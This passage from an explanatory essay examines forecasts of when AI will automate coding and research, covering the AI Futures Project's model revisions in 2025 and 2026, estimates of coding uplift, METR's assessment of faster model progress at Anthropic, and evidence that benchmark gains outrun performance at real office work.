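In December 2025, the forecasters replaced that year's model with one that lets readers enter their own values and see how the date changes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they concede much of the objection and list two "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons. First, people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which leads to vastly different dates. Second, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

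### Measuring how much AI speeds up programmers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added a second way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version assumes that the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The number of doublings is

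log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 4.2,

which takes 21 months and gives May 2028.

The threshold causes less trouble here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. But estimates of the present uplift differ a great deal:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder, with Kokotajlo's other values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure from METR's experiment with developers | May 2029 |
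| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

Both measurements have known faults. METR (2026) called its own results unreliable, chiefly because more and more developers refused to take part in a study that might make them work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the experiment probably underestimated the uplift. Staff surveys probably overestimate it. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

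A better method compares people who all use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. Nobody had to give up AI, so the refusals that spoiled the earlier experiment should be much less of a problem. The study was a pilot with one task, and it measures the gain from the older model to the newer one, not the total uplift from AI. Repeating it with each new model could provide the slope that the AI Futures Project now takes largely from staff surveys.

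The forecasters also tried company revenue as an anchor. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The same people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The forecasters' own dates differed far more. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively. All three forecasters had the same model and data, so the differences come from their judgement about the inputs and about what the model leaves out.

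### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Its December 2025 model gave later dates than *AI 2027*, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The revisions since then were:

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The December 2025 model |
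| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Shorter doubling time, strong new models, a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as anchors |

In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They did so because METR's revised suite showed a faster trend and new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. He lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

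A plain exponential, starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. With the old doubling time and threshold, the automated coder arrives in late 2031. The shorter doubling time brings that forward by about 18 months, and the lower threshold by another six. The larger change was based on data, but the threshold was cut on impression, and another forecaster could have seen the same model and left it at three years.

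In November the forecasters moved their forecast much further, to 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, for which Lifland's median had been 2030 three months earlier. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic.

### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

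METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about two, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

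Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI, close to 2 to the power 0.8. The result depends heavily on which models METR includes. When METR added models from other developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4, and raising that to the power 0.8 gives only 1.3. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to tests than its rivals do.

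That difference affects how surprising the finding is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A true figure of 1.3 would be at the top of that range, while 1.7 is far above it. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He adds that the acceleration is clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

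Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues used the estimate in several extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027.

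The February date deserves the least weight, because it comes from a small minority of simulations in a model that had just made a large error. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid that problem, but several of them rely on data from a single company over about a year. A slope estimated from such a short record is very uncertain by Farmer and Lafond's formula.

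### From a test score to the economy

Even a correct date for a 2,000-hour horizon would not be a date for AGI. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. METR's tasks suit someone new to a project, while employees know their colleagues, customers and code. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. Projects that last months usually need several people to work together, but every task in the original suite is self-contained.

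Abilities also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a necessary skill had a horizon a thousand times shorter than coding's and grew at the same rate, it would reach any given level 40 months later with a doubling time of four months, and almost six years later with a doubling time of seven. A forecast based only on the coding trend would miss that delay.

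The clearest recent evidence of a gap between AI systems' benchmark scores and their performance at ordinary office work comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI ability. METR's November tests found a similar gap. AI systems designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

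These results fit the view of Ege Erdil, who helped devise the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. He argued in 2025 that AI was probably decades from automating all remote work, partly because tests leave out much of what jobs require. FutureSearch, a company that contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, also expects the events in that scenario to happen much later than the dates given there, because real experiments can take months or years and AI needs to know a lot about the organisation it works in.

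Part of this objection now looks weaker. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up research despite the slow experiments and the missing context. But AI companies are unusually favourable places to use AI for research, because they have expert users, plenty of computing power and results that can often be measured by a test score. Even there, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate the work. The acceleration is good evidence that AI progress will stay fast, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to replace accountants or managers.

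Extrapolating the trend is the only part of this method with demonstrated predictive skill, and mostly over short periods. The threshold is a guess, but because the trend is exponential, a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by only 13 to 23 months. The delay between reaching the threshold and transforming the economy could add anything from months to decades, and forecasters have no measured trend from which to estimate it.

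For each new model, an organisation such as Epoch could publish the share of real assignments, by occupation, on which a manager would accept the model's work without changes. After a few years, forecasters could compare those figures with the models' time horizons to see whether a longer horizon brings more acceptable work, and how much more each doubling brings. They could then use the data to choose a threshold, and use hindcasting to estimate how large their errors usually are.
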